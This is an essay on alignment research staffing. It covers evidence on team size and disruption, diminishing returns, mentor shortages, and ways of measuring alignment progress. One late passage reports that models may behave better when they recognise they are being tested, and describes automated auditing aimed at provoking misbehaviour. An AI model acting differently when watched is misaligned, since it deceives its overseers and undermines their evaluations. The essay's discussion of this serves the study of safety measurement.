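A headcount doesn't show how researchers divide into teams. If 420 people work on alignment, they could form 210 pairs or 60 teams of seven. Research on other sciences suggests that team size may affect the kind of work teams do, though the researchers who study this disagree about how strong the effect is and even about its direction.

Science has been moving towards larger teams for decades. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi documented this in 2007 using nearly 20 million publications. According to Cummings's *Science Policy Research Report* (2018), they found that the share of science and engineering papers with more than one author rose from 50% in 1960 to 80% in 2000, and the average number of authors rose from 2 to 3.5. Teams also produce a growing share of US patents, now 80%, up from 45% in 1976, as Kim, Olmstead-Rumsey and Wang report in *Ideas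 and Firm Dynamics When It Takes Two to Tango* (2026).

### How the disruption index works

The best-known study of how team size affects research is by Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, which *Nature* published in 2019 under a slightly different title. It uses the disruption index, a citation measure of whether later papers cite a work instead of its predecessors or along with them:

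D = (n_i − n_j) ÷ (n_i + n_j + n_k)

Here n_i is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, n_j is the number that cite both the work and at least one of its references, and n_k is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the work. Suppose 60 later papers cite only the work, 20 cite both the work and its references, and 20 cite only the references. Then D = (60 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.4. If instead 20 cited only the work and 60 cited both, D would be −0.4.

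Scores run from −1, for work that only develops earlier ideas, to 1, for work that completely replaces them. Most papers score close to zero because they cite at least one famous predecessor, which makes n_k very large. If 1,920 papers in the example, rather than 20, had cited only the references, D would be 40 ÷ 2,000 = 0.02.

A paper with a negative score can still be important. Wolfgang Ketterle shared a Nobel Prize for producing a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter in which very cold atoms behave as one. His group made one in sodium shortly after other physicists had made one in rubidium, and later papers nearly always cite his group's paper together with earlier work.

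### Small teams and large teams

Wu and colleagues analyzed more than 42 million journal articles from 1954 to 2014, along with US patents and software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They ranked the works by disruption score and found that the average rank fell with each added team member. Between teams of one and teams of fifty, it fell by 70% for articles, 30% for patents and 50% for software. The software result is less certain than the other two because it comes from a network of only 26,900 projects.

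Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the 5% most cited papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the 5% most disruptive. Teams of ten were 50% more likely than solo authors to write a highly cited paper, but very unlikely to write a highly disruptive one. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and their own papers took longer to be cited.

Some of this effect reflects who works in small teams and what they work on. About two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers that the same author had written in teams of different sizes and adjusted for subject.

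However, using ranks makes the effect look larger than it is. When most scores are close to zero, a tiny difference can move a paper far up or down the ranking.

### Do longer reference lists explain the result?

The first major challenge concerned citation inflation, the growth over time in the number of papers and in the number of references each one makes. Longer reference lists tend to lower the disruption index, because a later paper is more likely to share at least one reference with the work it cites. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) controlled for this in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* and found that disruption rose slightly with team size. The difference between teams of 2 and 25 was 0.09 standard deviations, which they described as at the level of noise.

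Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that Petersen's group had counted citations for only five years, too short for small teams' work to get noticed. They reproduced the positive relationship between team size and disruption with a five-year window, but it turned negative when they followed papers for ten years or more.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran 320 versions of the analysis on 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005, varying the index, the citation window and the controls. Team size had a statistically significant negative effect in 222 versions and a significant positive one in 38. On average, longer citation windows raised the estimate slightly, the opposite of what the reply to Petersen implies. Comparing papers by the same author had a much larger effect, lowering the estimate.

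They then kept the 60 versions they could best justify. All of these compared papers by the same author, controlled for citation counts and followed papers for at least ten years. Larger teams scored significantly lower in 58 versions and significantly higher in none. But the average effect was tiny. Going from two authors to seven lowered the score by about 5% of a standard deviation, while the gap between a typical author and one at the 90th percentile was 30%. This is probably the fairest estimate available, though it covers mostly biology and medicine.

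Huang and Xie resumed the argument in October 2026 with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, an analysis of 47 million papers. They found that larger teams cite more references, even within the same decade. When they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors, disruption rose with team size.

This test may favour large teams. Suppose a later paper cites both a large team's paper and one of the references that Huang and Xie deleted from it. After the deletion, the later paper counts as citing only the team's paper, even though its authors also relied on the deleted reference. Only the larger teams' papers lost references, so only they gained from such errors. Huang and Xie call the deletion a diagnostic exercise, not an estimate of cause.

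They also proposed a new index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. If N papers cite the work, a of them also cite the reference, and b papers cite the reference but not the work, the score for that reference is

d = (N − 2a) ÷ (N + b)

On this measure, the average rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The measure is also far better than the original index at identifying recognised breakthroughs. Given a random Nobel Prize-winning paper and a random ordinary one, it ranks the winner higher 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the original index. For *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year, the original index ranks the breakthrough higher only 26% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance.

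Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within weeks, in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, that the new index can hardly identify developmental work. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 scored negative on the original index, and 106 of those scored positive on the new one. The sodium paper's score rose from −0.55 to +0.61.

The formula shows why. Suppose 1,000 papers cite a work, and 100 papers cite one of its minor references. Even if all 100 also cite the work, d = (1,000 − 200) ÷ 1,000 = 0.8. A paper with nine such references and one major predecessor that scores −0.6 gets an average of 0.66, however much it draws on that predecessor. So the new index partly measures whether a paper has more citations than the works it cites. Prize-winning papers do have more, which may be why the index identifies them so well. Papers by large teams also get more citations, which could explain some of the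 rise from 0.19 to 0.25.

Lin and colleagues also found that, among papers with the same number of references, those with several authors were still more likely than solo papers to be in the most developmental 5%. This supports half of the original claim, that large teams develop, but it doesn't show that small teams produce more of the most disruptive papers. *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (2025) reports that the number of references accounts for only about 3% of the link between team size and disruption. That is evidence against Huang and Xie, but they found that the index falls steeply over the first 30 references and then levels off, a pattern that a simple regression could easily miss.

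### The separate dispute about declining disruption

In 2023 Park, Leahey and Funk used the same index to argue that papers and patents had become steadily less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. The most damaging criticism of that claim has little to do with team size.

A paper with no recorded references scores 1 once anyone cites it, because n_j and n_k are both zero. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that a fault in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a score of 1 from a chart in the 2023 study, though they remained in the analysis. Without them, the decline in papers' disruption scores almost disappeared. Holst and colleagues also checked 100 papers that a different database listed as having no references, and 93 did have some. Such gaps are more common in older records,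 so better record-keeping could look like falling disruption.

In reply, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) pointed out in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that 48 of those 100 papers were also in their original study's database, which listed references for 45 of them. They found that a fifth of the critics' sample was non-research material, such as editorials, obituaries and *For Dummies* guides. When they excluded every paper without references, average disruption still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

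*Nature* published the criticism and a reply on the same day in August 2026. VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, says correcting the errors removes almost all of the decline, while INSEAD, Park's business school, says the decline remains large. The critics' title now claims only that the artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, which is easier to defend than their 2024 title.

The main criticisms bear on the two claims differently:

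| Criticism | Small teams disrupt more | Disruption has declined |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reference lists lower the score | Serious, because larger teams cite more | Serious, because lists have grown |
| Missing references create false scores of 1 | Minor | Serious |
| Bolder authors may choose small teams | Serious | Not directly relevant |
| Many citations are a formality and show no real influence | Relevant | Relevant |

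Missing references could also have affected the team-size result if solo papers had more of them. But Huang and Xie still found the usual negative slope on the original index after excluding papers with fewer than five references. Leibel and Bornmann used only papers whose references were all in their database and still found a small negative effect.

### Evidence about cause

Comparing papers by the same author removes lasting differences between people, but not differences between their projects. A researcher might pursue her strangest idea with one friend and join a team of 12 for a routine study. The small team's paper would be more disruptive, but adding people to that team wouldn't necessarily have changed the idea.

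Studies of authors also leave out every team that never published. If nine in ten risky projects by pairs fail and produce no paper, the index covers only the tenth. The number of authors can also differ from the number of people who did the work. Cummings describes a hypothetical paper that lists five authors, though nine people contributed at different stages.

As of 2018, Cummings could find no randomised trial of team size in science. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, since published in *Organization Science*, reports a related experiment at Procter & Gamble. It randomly assigned 791 professionals to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI produced proposals as good as those from pairs without it. The random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than any of the citation studies, but the work took one day and the judges rated product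 proposals, so the experiment can't show whether two researchers with AI agents could do the work of a larger alignment team over a year.

### Dividing a fixed number of alignment researchers

Leibel and Bornmann's estimate gives a rough comparison between pairs and teams of seven for the 420 researchers. Suppose 5% of papers by teams of seven count as highly disruptive. If scores followed a bell curve, which they don't quite, a shift of 5% of a standard deviation would raise the share to about 5.5% for pairs.

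| | Papers a year | Highly disruptive papers |
|---|---|---|
| 60 teams of seven, one paper each | 60 | 3.0 |
| 210 pairs, each taking 3.5 times as long per paper | 60 | 3.3 |
| 210 pairs, one paper each | 210 | 11.6 |

The difference between the first two rows comes from the effect that researchers have debated in these studies for years. It is much smaller than the difference between the last two rows, which depends only on how quickly pairs work. For someone dividing up the field, how much each person gets done in teams of different sizes therefore matters much more than the debated effect. The evidence on this is mixed. Cummings's review found that larger teams produce more papers and citations in total, as you would expect from seven people rather than two, but have more trouble coordinating.

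The studies also measure team size by the number of authors on a paper, not by the size of the organisation that employs them. A company with 40 safety researchers can publish papers by three people, and two small charities can write a paper together. So a finding that small teams produce more disruptive work would not be a reason to prefer small organisations.

Evidence about organisations comes from patents. In the economic model of Kim and colleagues, teamwork draws inventors into large firms and away from small ones, even though small firms' ideas bring disproportionately large benefits to everyone else. Alignment could have a similar problem if large AI companies hire researchers and keep their results private. But some experiments require the most capable models, which those companies have. Interpretability work on a company's unreleased model clearly suits a large organisation, while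 theoretical work on the goals of agents needs little more than time.

Splitting the field into small groups might not lead to bolder work. Wu and colleagues found that small teams with funding from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. They suggested that this might be because reviewers are cautious or because applicants try to please them. Many small alignment groups depend on grants, so they could face the same pressure.

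More money may also enlarge teams instead of creating new ones. In *The Rise of Teamwork and Career Prospects in Academic Science*, Andalón, de Fontenay and colleagues link the doubling of the US National Institutes of Health's budget to a significant increase in team size. They also find that larger teams can fully account for the decline in young scientists' chances of getting a permanent academic post, because universities still mostly reward individuals. This is a reason for concern in AI alignment, which trains thousands of fellows for a few hundred jobs.

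Citation patterns from biology or physics may not apply to alignment at all. The pattern in Wu and colleagues' data held in about 90% of disciplines, but the consistent exceptions included engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. The data left out conference papers, and many alignment researchers also publish mainly at conferences.

Most alignment papers are also too new to score, because scores can take ten years or more to settle. By then, AI agents may do so much of the work that the number of human authors is a poor measure of team size.

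Disruption also differs from progress on alignment. If one group invents a way to detect deception in models, other groups need to repeat the experiment, try to defeat the method and make it work on larger models. Their papers would cite the original and its predecessors and probably score as developmental. A paper that sent everyone in a new but mistaken direction could score close to 1.

Cummings wants funders to run experiments on how they assess team size. An alignment funder could go further and randomly assign comparable projects enough money for either two or seven researchers. But if the true effect on disruption is 5% of a standard deviation, a trial would need about 12,600 papers for an 80% chance of detecting it, more than five times as many safety papers as the three main machine-learning conferences have accepted since 2019. A trial could more realistically measure how much work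 each researcher completes, which would give the funder an answer within a few years.

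## Whether a larger field makes faster progress

However researchers divide into teams, someone thinking of joining them wants to know how much one more person would add. 80,000 Hours uses a framework that multiplies three factors:

value of one more person = (value of solving 1% of the problem) × (percentage solved when the workforce grows by 1%) × (percentage growth from one person)

The third factor is neglectedness. One recruit enlarges a field of 400 people by 0.25% and a field of 4,000 by 0.025%. If the other two factors don't change with the field's size, a recruit's value is inversely proportional to the number of people already in the field. So if the field had 4,000 members in 2022, rather than the 400 that 80,000 Hours estimated, each recruit was worth a tenth as much as readers of that estimate would have inferred.

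Keeping the second factor constant means assuming logarithmic returns. If progress equals k × ln(N), each extra person adds about k/N and every doubling adds the same amount, so going from 400 people to 800 would achieve as much as going from 4,000 to 8,000.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the case for this assumption in a series of essays. Cotton-Barratt imagines a field with many separate problems, whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude and has little to do with their value. If ten problems take one researcher-year each, ten take 10 and ten take 100, the three groups require 10, 100 and 1,000 researcher-years in total, but each brings about the same benefit. Each tenfold increase in effort therefore achieves roughly as much as the one before.

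The pattern is similar if researchers choose the problems that offer the most benefit for the effort. If they know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once, returns diminish more slowly. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulated fields, with 100 problems, doubling the total effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 reduced the value of further work by a factor of 1.4, compared with a factor of 2 under logarithmic returns. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) also cites data on drug approvals and past research progress as support for logarithmic returns.

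This argument assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the others. Many alignment researchers doubt that this is true in their field, because they think one central problem matters most, such as how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) deals with that case. If nobody knows whether a problem will take ten researcher-years or ten thousand, each doubling of effort has about the same chance of solving it. The expected return therefore grows with the logarithm of total effort, although the problem will end up either solved or unsolved.

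The law also depends on the total work ever done in a field, rather than the number of people in it this year. Suppose 400 people have each worked for ten years, for a total of 4,000 researcher-years, and the field then jumps to 4,000 people. A year later the total is 8,000, so further work is worth half as much as before the jump, not a tenth. It would be worth a tenth as much only if the field had had ten times as many people all along and the extra people were left out of the count.

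N should also exclude people whose work has little to do with the newcomer's. If the 3,600 people whom a narrow count leaves out spend a tenth of their time on the same problems, they add 360 full-time equivalents to the 400, and the newcomer's value falls by a factor of 1.9. The published totals differ mostly because some include people like these, so replacing 400 with 4,000 in the formula probably exaggerates how crowded the field is.

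### When an extra person makes the others more useful

Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the assumption of logarithmic returns is least reliable at the beginning and end of a field. In a very small field, each new person may add more than the last. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, raising vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would have done almost nothing to protect billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion could have done a great deal. The extra $1 million could still have been valuable if it had persuaded others to spend more.

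A research field also needs a minimum number of people to work well, because a lone team has nobody to repeat its experiments and a newcomer needs someone to learn from. When only a few dozen people worked on alignment, another ten may well have made the rest more productive. This is less plausible in a field of more than a thousand people, but some parts of it are still tiny. The three main machine-learning conferences had accepted only nine papers on controlling untrusted models by 2026. Someone joining such a small group could benefit if it had twice as many members.

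### Research productivity in other fields

Economists have studied diminishing returns in other fields by measuring research productivity, the rate of progress divided by the research effort behind it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) finds that effort has risen substantially while productivity has fallen sharply. In its best-known example, the number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then.

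These are some of the results in their 2017 working paper:

| Case | Years | Growth in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 times | by a factor of 18 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23 times | by a factor of 52 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23 times | by a factor of 19 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6 times | by a factor of 12 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11 times | by a factor of 4 |
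| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9 times | by a factor of 5 |
| Cancer deaths avoided | 1975–2006 | 14 times | by a factor of 5 |
| Heart disease deaths avoided | 1968–2011 | 24 times | by a factor of 25 |

For most of these cases, "effort" is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers, so a laboratory that buys expensive equipment counts as having more researchers than it employs. Bloom and colleagues had no spending data for cancer and heart disease, so they measured effort by the number of published clinical trials and progress by the years of life saved.

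The size of the decline depends on which research Bloom and colleagues count. For chips, productivity falls by a factor of 8 to 26 across different measures of the whole industry's research, and by a factor of 347 for Intel alone. The crop figures in the table cover only research on better seeds. When research on protecting crops is included, productivity in cotton rises by 1.3% a year. For cancer, productivity falls by a factor of 5 if only trials are counted, but by 1.2 if all publications are.

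The definition also makes a fall in productivity more likely, because it measures progress in chips and crops as percentage growth. If the same number of researchers raise a yield from 100 to 110 and then from 110 to 120, they add ten units each time, but the growth rate drops from 10% to 9.1%, and measured productivity drops with it. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But they also found falling productivity when they counted drugs and years of life in absolute numbers rather than percentages.

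Cancer research also offers some evidence of increasing returns at an early stage, because its productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before falling. In 1985, each published trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one.

Other economists dispute what is getting harder. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, find that American firms now get more patents per unit of research, and that patents are about as closely correlated with growth as before. The part of firms' growth that patents don't explain has declined. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) finds that research in American manufacturing became much more effective at raising productivity between 1976 and 2018, but that new ideas also made rivals' technology obsolete sooner.

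Something similar could happen in alignment if the safety methods developed for each generation of models fail on the next. Researchers could then find good ideas as quickly as ever while the models became no safer. Nobody can calculate research productivity for alignment, because the field has no measure of progress equivalent to transistors per chip or bushels per acre.

### The idea-production equation

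Growth economists often describe research with an equation for how much new knowledge a field produces each year:

growth in A = θ × S^λ × A^φ

A is the existing stock of knowledge, measured in units such as crop yields or transistors per chip. S is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) shows how output changes when more people work at the same time. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. The exponent φ (phi) shows how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if past discoveries help researchers make new ones, and negative if the easy discoveries are already gone.

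"Growth" here means an amount, such as ten extra bushels, not a percentage. A fixed number of researchers can sustain constant percentage growth only if φ is 1. Economists often report how far φ falls short of 1, written β = 1 − φ. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the American economy, assuming λ is 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a similar estimate of 3.1 for the economy. By this measure, chips have unusually mild diminishing returns, and research productivity in chips fell quickly because companies increased their research effort so fast.

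For a field deciding whether to expand, λ matters most in the short run. If λ is 0.5, doubling the workforce multiplies output by 2^0.5, or 1.41. Other values give very different results:

| λ | Output if the workforce doubles | Output if it grows tenfold | Value of an added person after tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times | 32% of the earlier value |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 5.6 times | 56% |
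| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 100% |
| 1.2 | 2.30 times | 15.8 times | 158% |

The 1/N rule would put the last column at 10%, so it implies a lower value for a newcomer to a large field than any row here. The two approaches aren't strictly comparable, because the table covers one year's output and leaves out φ. Even so, the table shows that a tenfold error in the headcount need not cause a tenfold error in the estimate of a newcomer's value.

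Economists have not agreed on a value for λ. Bloom and colleagues mainly use 1, partly because dividing spending by wages already gives less weight to less talented recruits, and they check their results with 0.75. They note that λ could exceed 1 if researchers benefit from each other's presence. λ is probably lower when a field doubles within a year than when it grows gradually, because sudden growth leads to more duplication and lower average talent. This is a concern for alignment, whose training programmes are growing fast.

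Estimates for AI software combine λ with the other exponents into the "returns to research effort", the number of times that software improvement doubles when total past research doubles. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates 1.07 for the efficiency of AI software, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, doubling total past research would make software about 2.1 times as efficient, but the interval runs from 1.4 to 5.7 times.

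By the same calculation, returns would be about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the whole economy, so they vary widely even among fields with good data. Alignment's returns could be anywhere in that range. If they were 0.5, doubling all past alignment research would multiply progress by only 1.41, whereas doubling all past research on AI software made that software twice as efficient. Alignment could then fall behind even if its workforce grew as fast as the capabilities workforce.

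### Crowded fields and their stars

A larger field might also make slower progress if nobody can keep up with what its members write. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, tested this on 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects. They expected overloaded readers to rely on famous papers, and new ideas to crowd each other out when too many arrived at once.

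Citations became more concentrated as subjects grew. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of its citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

Chu and Evans also found that the most-cited papers changed less from year to year in larger subjects. The correlation between one year's ranking of a subject's 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was 0.25 in subjects with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in those with 100,000. The share of new papers with a positive score on the disruption index fell from 49% to 13% over the same range of sizes, though that index has the problems with reference lists described earlier.

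These patterns don't prove that size slows a field down. Subjects usually grow as they age, and in their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans describe how researchers in a young subject might explore many directions and settle on a fruitful one, which then attracts more people. Size still had a significant effect after they adjusted for time, but they say they can't rule out other causes. Stable citations can also accompany rapid progress. Few people would call molecular biology stagnant, though its most-cited paper has been the same one every year since 1982.

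Where alignment falls in this range depends on how one defines the field. Silva and Oduro counted 1,282 safety papers in 2025, which would make alignment a small field where close to half of new papers would score as disruptive. ETO's broad definition gives more than 9,000 papers a year, and in a field that size, Chu and Evans's figures imply that only a little over a quarter would. The amount a specialist can read is probably the better guide. A specialist might skim 1,282 papers in a year, at about five per working day, but not 9,000.

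Crowding may also depend on who leads a field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared the small subfields where these scientists had worked with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

After a star scientist died, publications by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, and those by non-collaborators rose by 8.6%. The total rose by about 5%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the most-cited 1% rose by 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter hardly changed.

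Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge the stars, most of whom don't seem to have used control of grants or journals to keep them away. The result held for both sudden and expected deaths, which makes it less likely that the stars had arranged who would succeed them. The study is good evidence about cause, but it measures papers and citations rather than cures. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the result to fields that organise their research differently.

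Alignment has a few prominent researchers, and newcomers often learn the field from them. If alignment resembled the life sciences, losing one of these researchers would reduce the output of their closest colleagues and might open the topic to others. But the outsiders who took up such topics in the life sciences came from a very large workforce of experienced scientists, and alignment has few experienced people who could take over.

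### Many juniors and few mentors

Tadepalli's main objection to the idea-production equation is that it treats researchers as interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that depend on each other, only some of which AI can do. In this model, the remaining tasks eventually limit the pace of research, however many copies of the AI there are.

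The same model can describe junior and senior researchers. Suppose juniors can do half of the tasks, only seniors can do the rest, and extra work on one half makes up for only part of a shortage in the other. With one convenient choice of numbers, Tadepalli's formula becomes

output = 4 ÷ (1/juniors + 1/seniors)

| Seniors | Juniors | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 100 | 200 | 267 |
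| 100 | 1,000 | 364 |
| 200 | 200 | 400 |

Doubling both groups doubles the output, but increasing only the number of juniors tenfold raises it by 82%. With 100 seniors, the output stays below 400 however many juniors there are. Someone judging by headcount, which rises from 200 to 1,100 in the third row, would greatly overestimate the field's progress.

Alignment seems to be in roughly this position. More than 2,000 research fellows were due to finish their programmes in 2026, and many of those programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so the field has plenty of talented beginners. But organisations struggle to find experienced people to supervise them. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that this shortage makes them extremely selective. They look for recruits who can already work with little supervision, which few beginners can do.

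Short fellowships hide the shortage of mentors because each mentor can take several groups a year. Suppose a mentor can guide four people at a time, and fellowships run three times a year. About 190 mentors could then train 2,250 fellows annually. But junior employees need guidance all year, so the same mentors could supervise only 760 of them at a time. If each needed three years of help, organisations could take on about 250 new ones a year. These numbers are invented, but they show how a field can train thousands of people a year and have enough mentors to hire only a few hundred.

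The shortage should ease as today's juniors gain experience, if they can find somewhere to gain it. Research managers could help sooner. They are also hard to find, but they don't need to be outstanding researchers, so the field could recruit some from elsewhere. AI agents may worsen the shortage for now, because they can already do some of the work that organisations used to give to juniors, while people still do most of the planning and checking.

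How neglected the field is therefore depends on who is considering joining it. For a beginner, the relevant headcount includes thousands of other beginners competing for the same mentors. For someone who has already run a research group, it may be a few hundred at most, and one such person could make several juniors productive. 80,000 Hours gives only a single total, which doesn't separate the two groups.

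It doesn't account for differences between research topics either. Silva and Oduro's collection has almost seven times as many papers on interpretability as on scalable oversight. If the two topics were equally important and equally tractable, the 1/N rule would make an extra paper on scalable oversight worth almost seven times as much as an extra one on interpretability. But they may not be equally tractable. University researchers can study the inside of a small public model, but they can't yet practise supervising a system more capable than people at everything, because nobody has one.

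Mentors could also reinforce the imbalance. Fellows usually work on their mentor's topic, so if a topic already has many senior researchers, they will train many more people to work on it. That is a problem only if the popular topic has reached diminishing returns, and counts of papers can't show whether it has.

### Would a few thousand people be enough?

Instead of estimating returns, some people compare alignment with past projects. The commenter who suggested a minimum of a few thousand full-time equivalents relied on examples like these:

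| Project | Approximate workforce |
|---|---|
| Newton's law of gravitation | 1 |
| ITER, an experimental fusion reactor | 2,000 engineers and scientists, 5,000 people in all |
| Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine | 2,000 researchers, plus 3,000 people in manufacturing and logistics |
| Human Genome Project | 3,000 researchers at about 20 centres |
| CERN and its Large Hadron Collider | 3,000 researchers on site, 15,000 collaborators elsewhere |
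| Apollo programme | 400,000 |

The commenter treated Newton and Apollo as extremes and considered the four in between more comparable, because they were recent, technical and focused on one challenge. These four show that a few thousand people can accomplish something very difficult. But the figures came from ChatGPT with web search, and the choice of examples largely determines the answer.

Most of the examples are also successes. It would be just as easy to list problems that thousands of researchers have failed to solve, such as cancer. ITER is an odd choice for a list of successes, since it is still under construction and has not yet produced any fusion.

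The successful projects had clearer goals, too. The Human Genome Project could divide the genome among its centres and measure how much they had sequenced. CERN's engineers were building a machine to a design. Alignment researchers don't agree on what a solution would look like or how to tell whether they have one, so they can't divide the work into known pieces and hire enough people to finish them.

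The workforce figures also leave out earlier research, so they understate how much work the problem took. The vaccine's developers drew on decades of messenger RNA research by people who wouldn't be counted as members of the project. Leech made the same point about academic AI research and alignment.

The comparisons also mix different kinds of total. The figure of 3,000 people for the Human Genome Project may include everyone who took part between 1990 and 2003, or only those working on it at its peak. If it includes everyone, and each person stayed for four years, the average workforce was about 900. Most published totals for alignment cover a single year.

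Another reader argued that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. That is a good reason to aim above the minimum, whatever it is, but it supports recruiting experienced researchers more than beginners, because thousands more beginners would compete for the time of the same few mentors.

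## Headcount, funding and output compared as measures of progress

Judging whether a few thousand people are enough requires a measure of progress, and alignment researchers have not agreed on one. Progress could mean that researchers have solved problems, that the models people use behave better, that developers have adopted safer methods, or that experts think the field is closer to its goal. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a team might solve a problem without any company adopting the solution, or a company might fix a model's behaviour without understanding why the fix worked.

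### Four kinds of progress

The 2025 edition of Arb Research's review is the nearest thing to a record of problems solved, and it also tracks ideas that didn't work out. But its entries describe what researchers are trying, and the field has no agreed list of problems to solve. The reviewers also worked too quickly to judge whether a claimed solution works.

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote *Alignment is not solved* after November 2025. It describes the company's main measure of how models behave in use. An AI agent receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. Another model then judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was a lot more aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, from November, was better still.

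Leike calls this method very imperfect but the best available. A model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test. Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 good at recognising tests, and estimated that the effect was minor compared with the overall improvement. That estimate covers only Anthropic's own models. The auditing agent also finds only the kinds of misbehaviour it tries to provoke.

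One measure of the methods developers adopt is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, which assesses nine companies on 37 indicators using evidence up to June 3. Some indicators cover practices that draw on safety research, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. Others, such as whistleblowing policies and military work, have little to do with alignment. An indicator can show that a company has a practice without showing that it works, and companies can later abandon their practices. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds.

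The index also measures expert judgement, because seven researchers and governance experts grade companies on the evidence. In July 2026 the best grade for existential safety was a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI shared. Fortune (2025) reported Ds and Fs in this category for the previous edition, so the experts saw little movement in half a year. However, the grades cover only companies, so a breakthrough at a university wouldn't change them until a company used it.

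Small differences in score can also change a grade. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because it scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. If all seven reviewers graded all six domains and every grade counted equally, raising about three of those 42 grades by one notch would have kept OpenAI at C+.

Another option is to ask alignment researchers. AE Studio's earlier *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that they generally did not believe current research was on track to solve alignment. Leike now thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable, though he says nobody has yet solved the hard part, which is aligning models whose actions people can no longer understand.

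### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Safety benchmarks, which are standard tests that give each model a score, might measure research output by its effects, since better safety methods should raise scores. Scores might also rise simply because models have become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated how often safety scores follow capability.

They took 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the tests on the same scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most between models:

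capability score = w1 × (score on test 1) + w2 × (score on test 2) + … + w12 × (score on test 12)

This single number captured 70.8% of the variation in the models' results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If there are n models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then without ties

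correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

Suppose two rankings of five models are the same except that the first and second models swap places, and so do the third and fourth. Then d² is 1 for four of the models, and the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. These are some of the results, scored so that higher is safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
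| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
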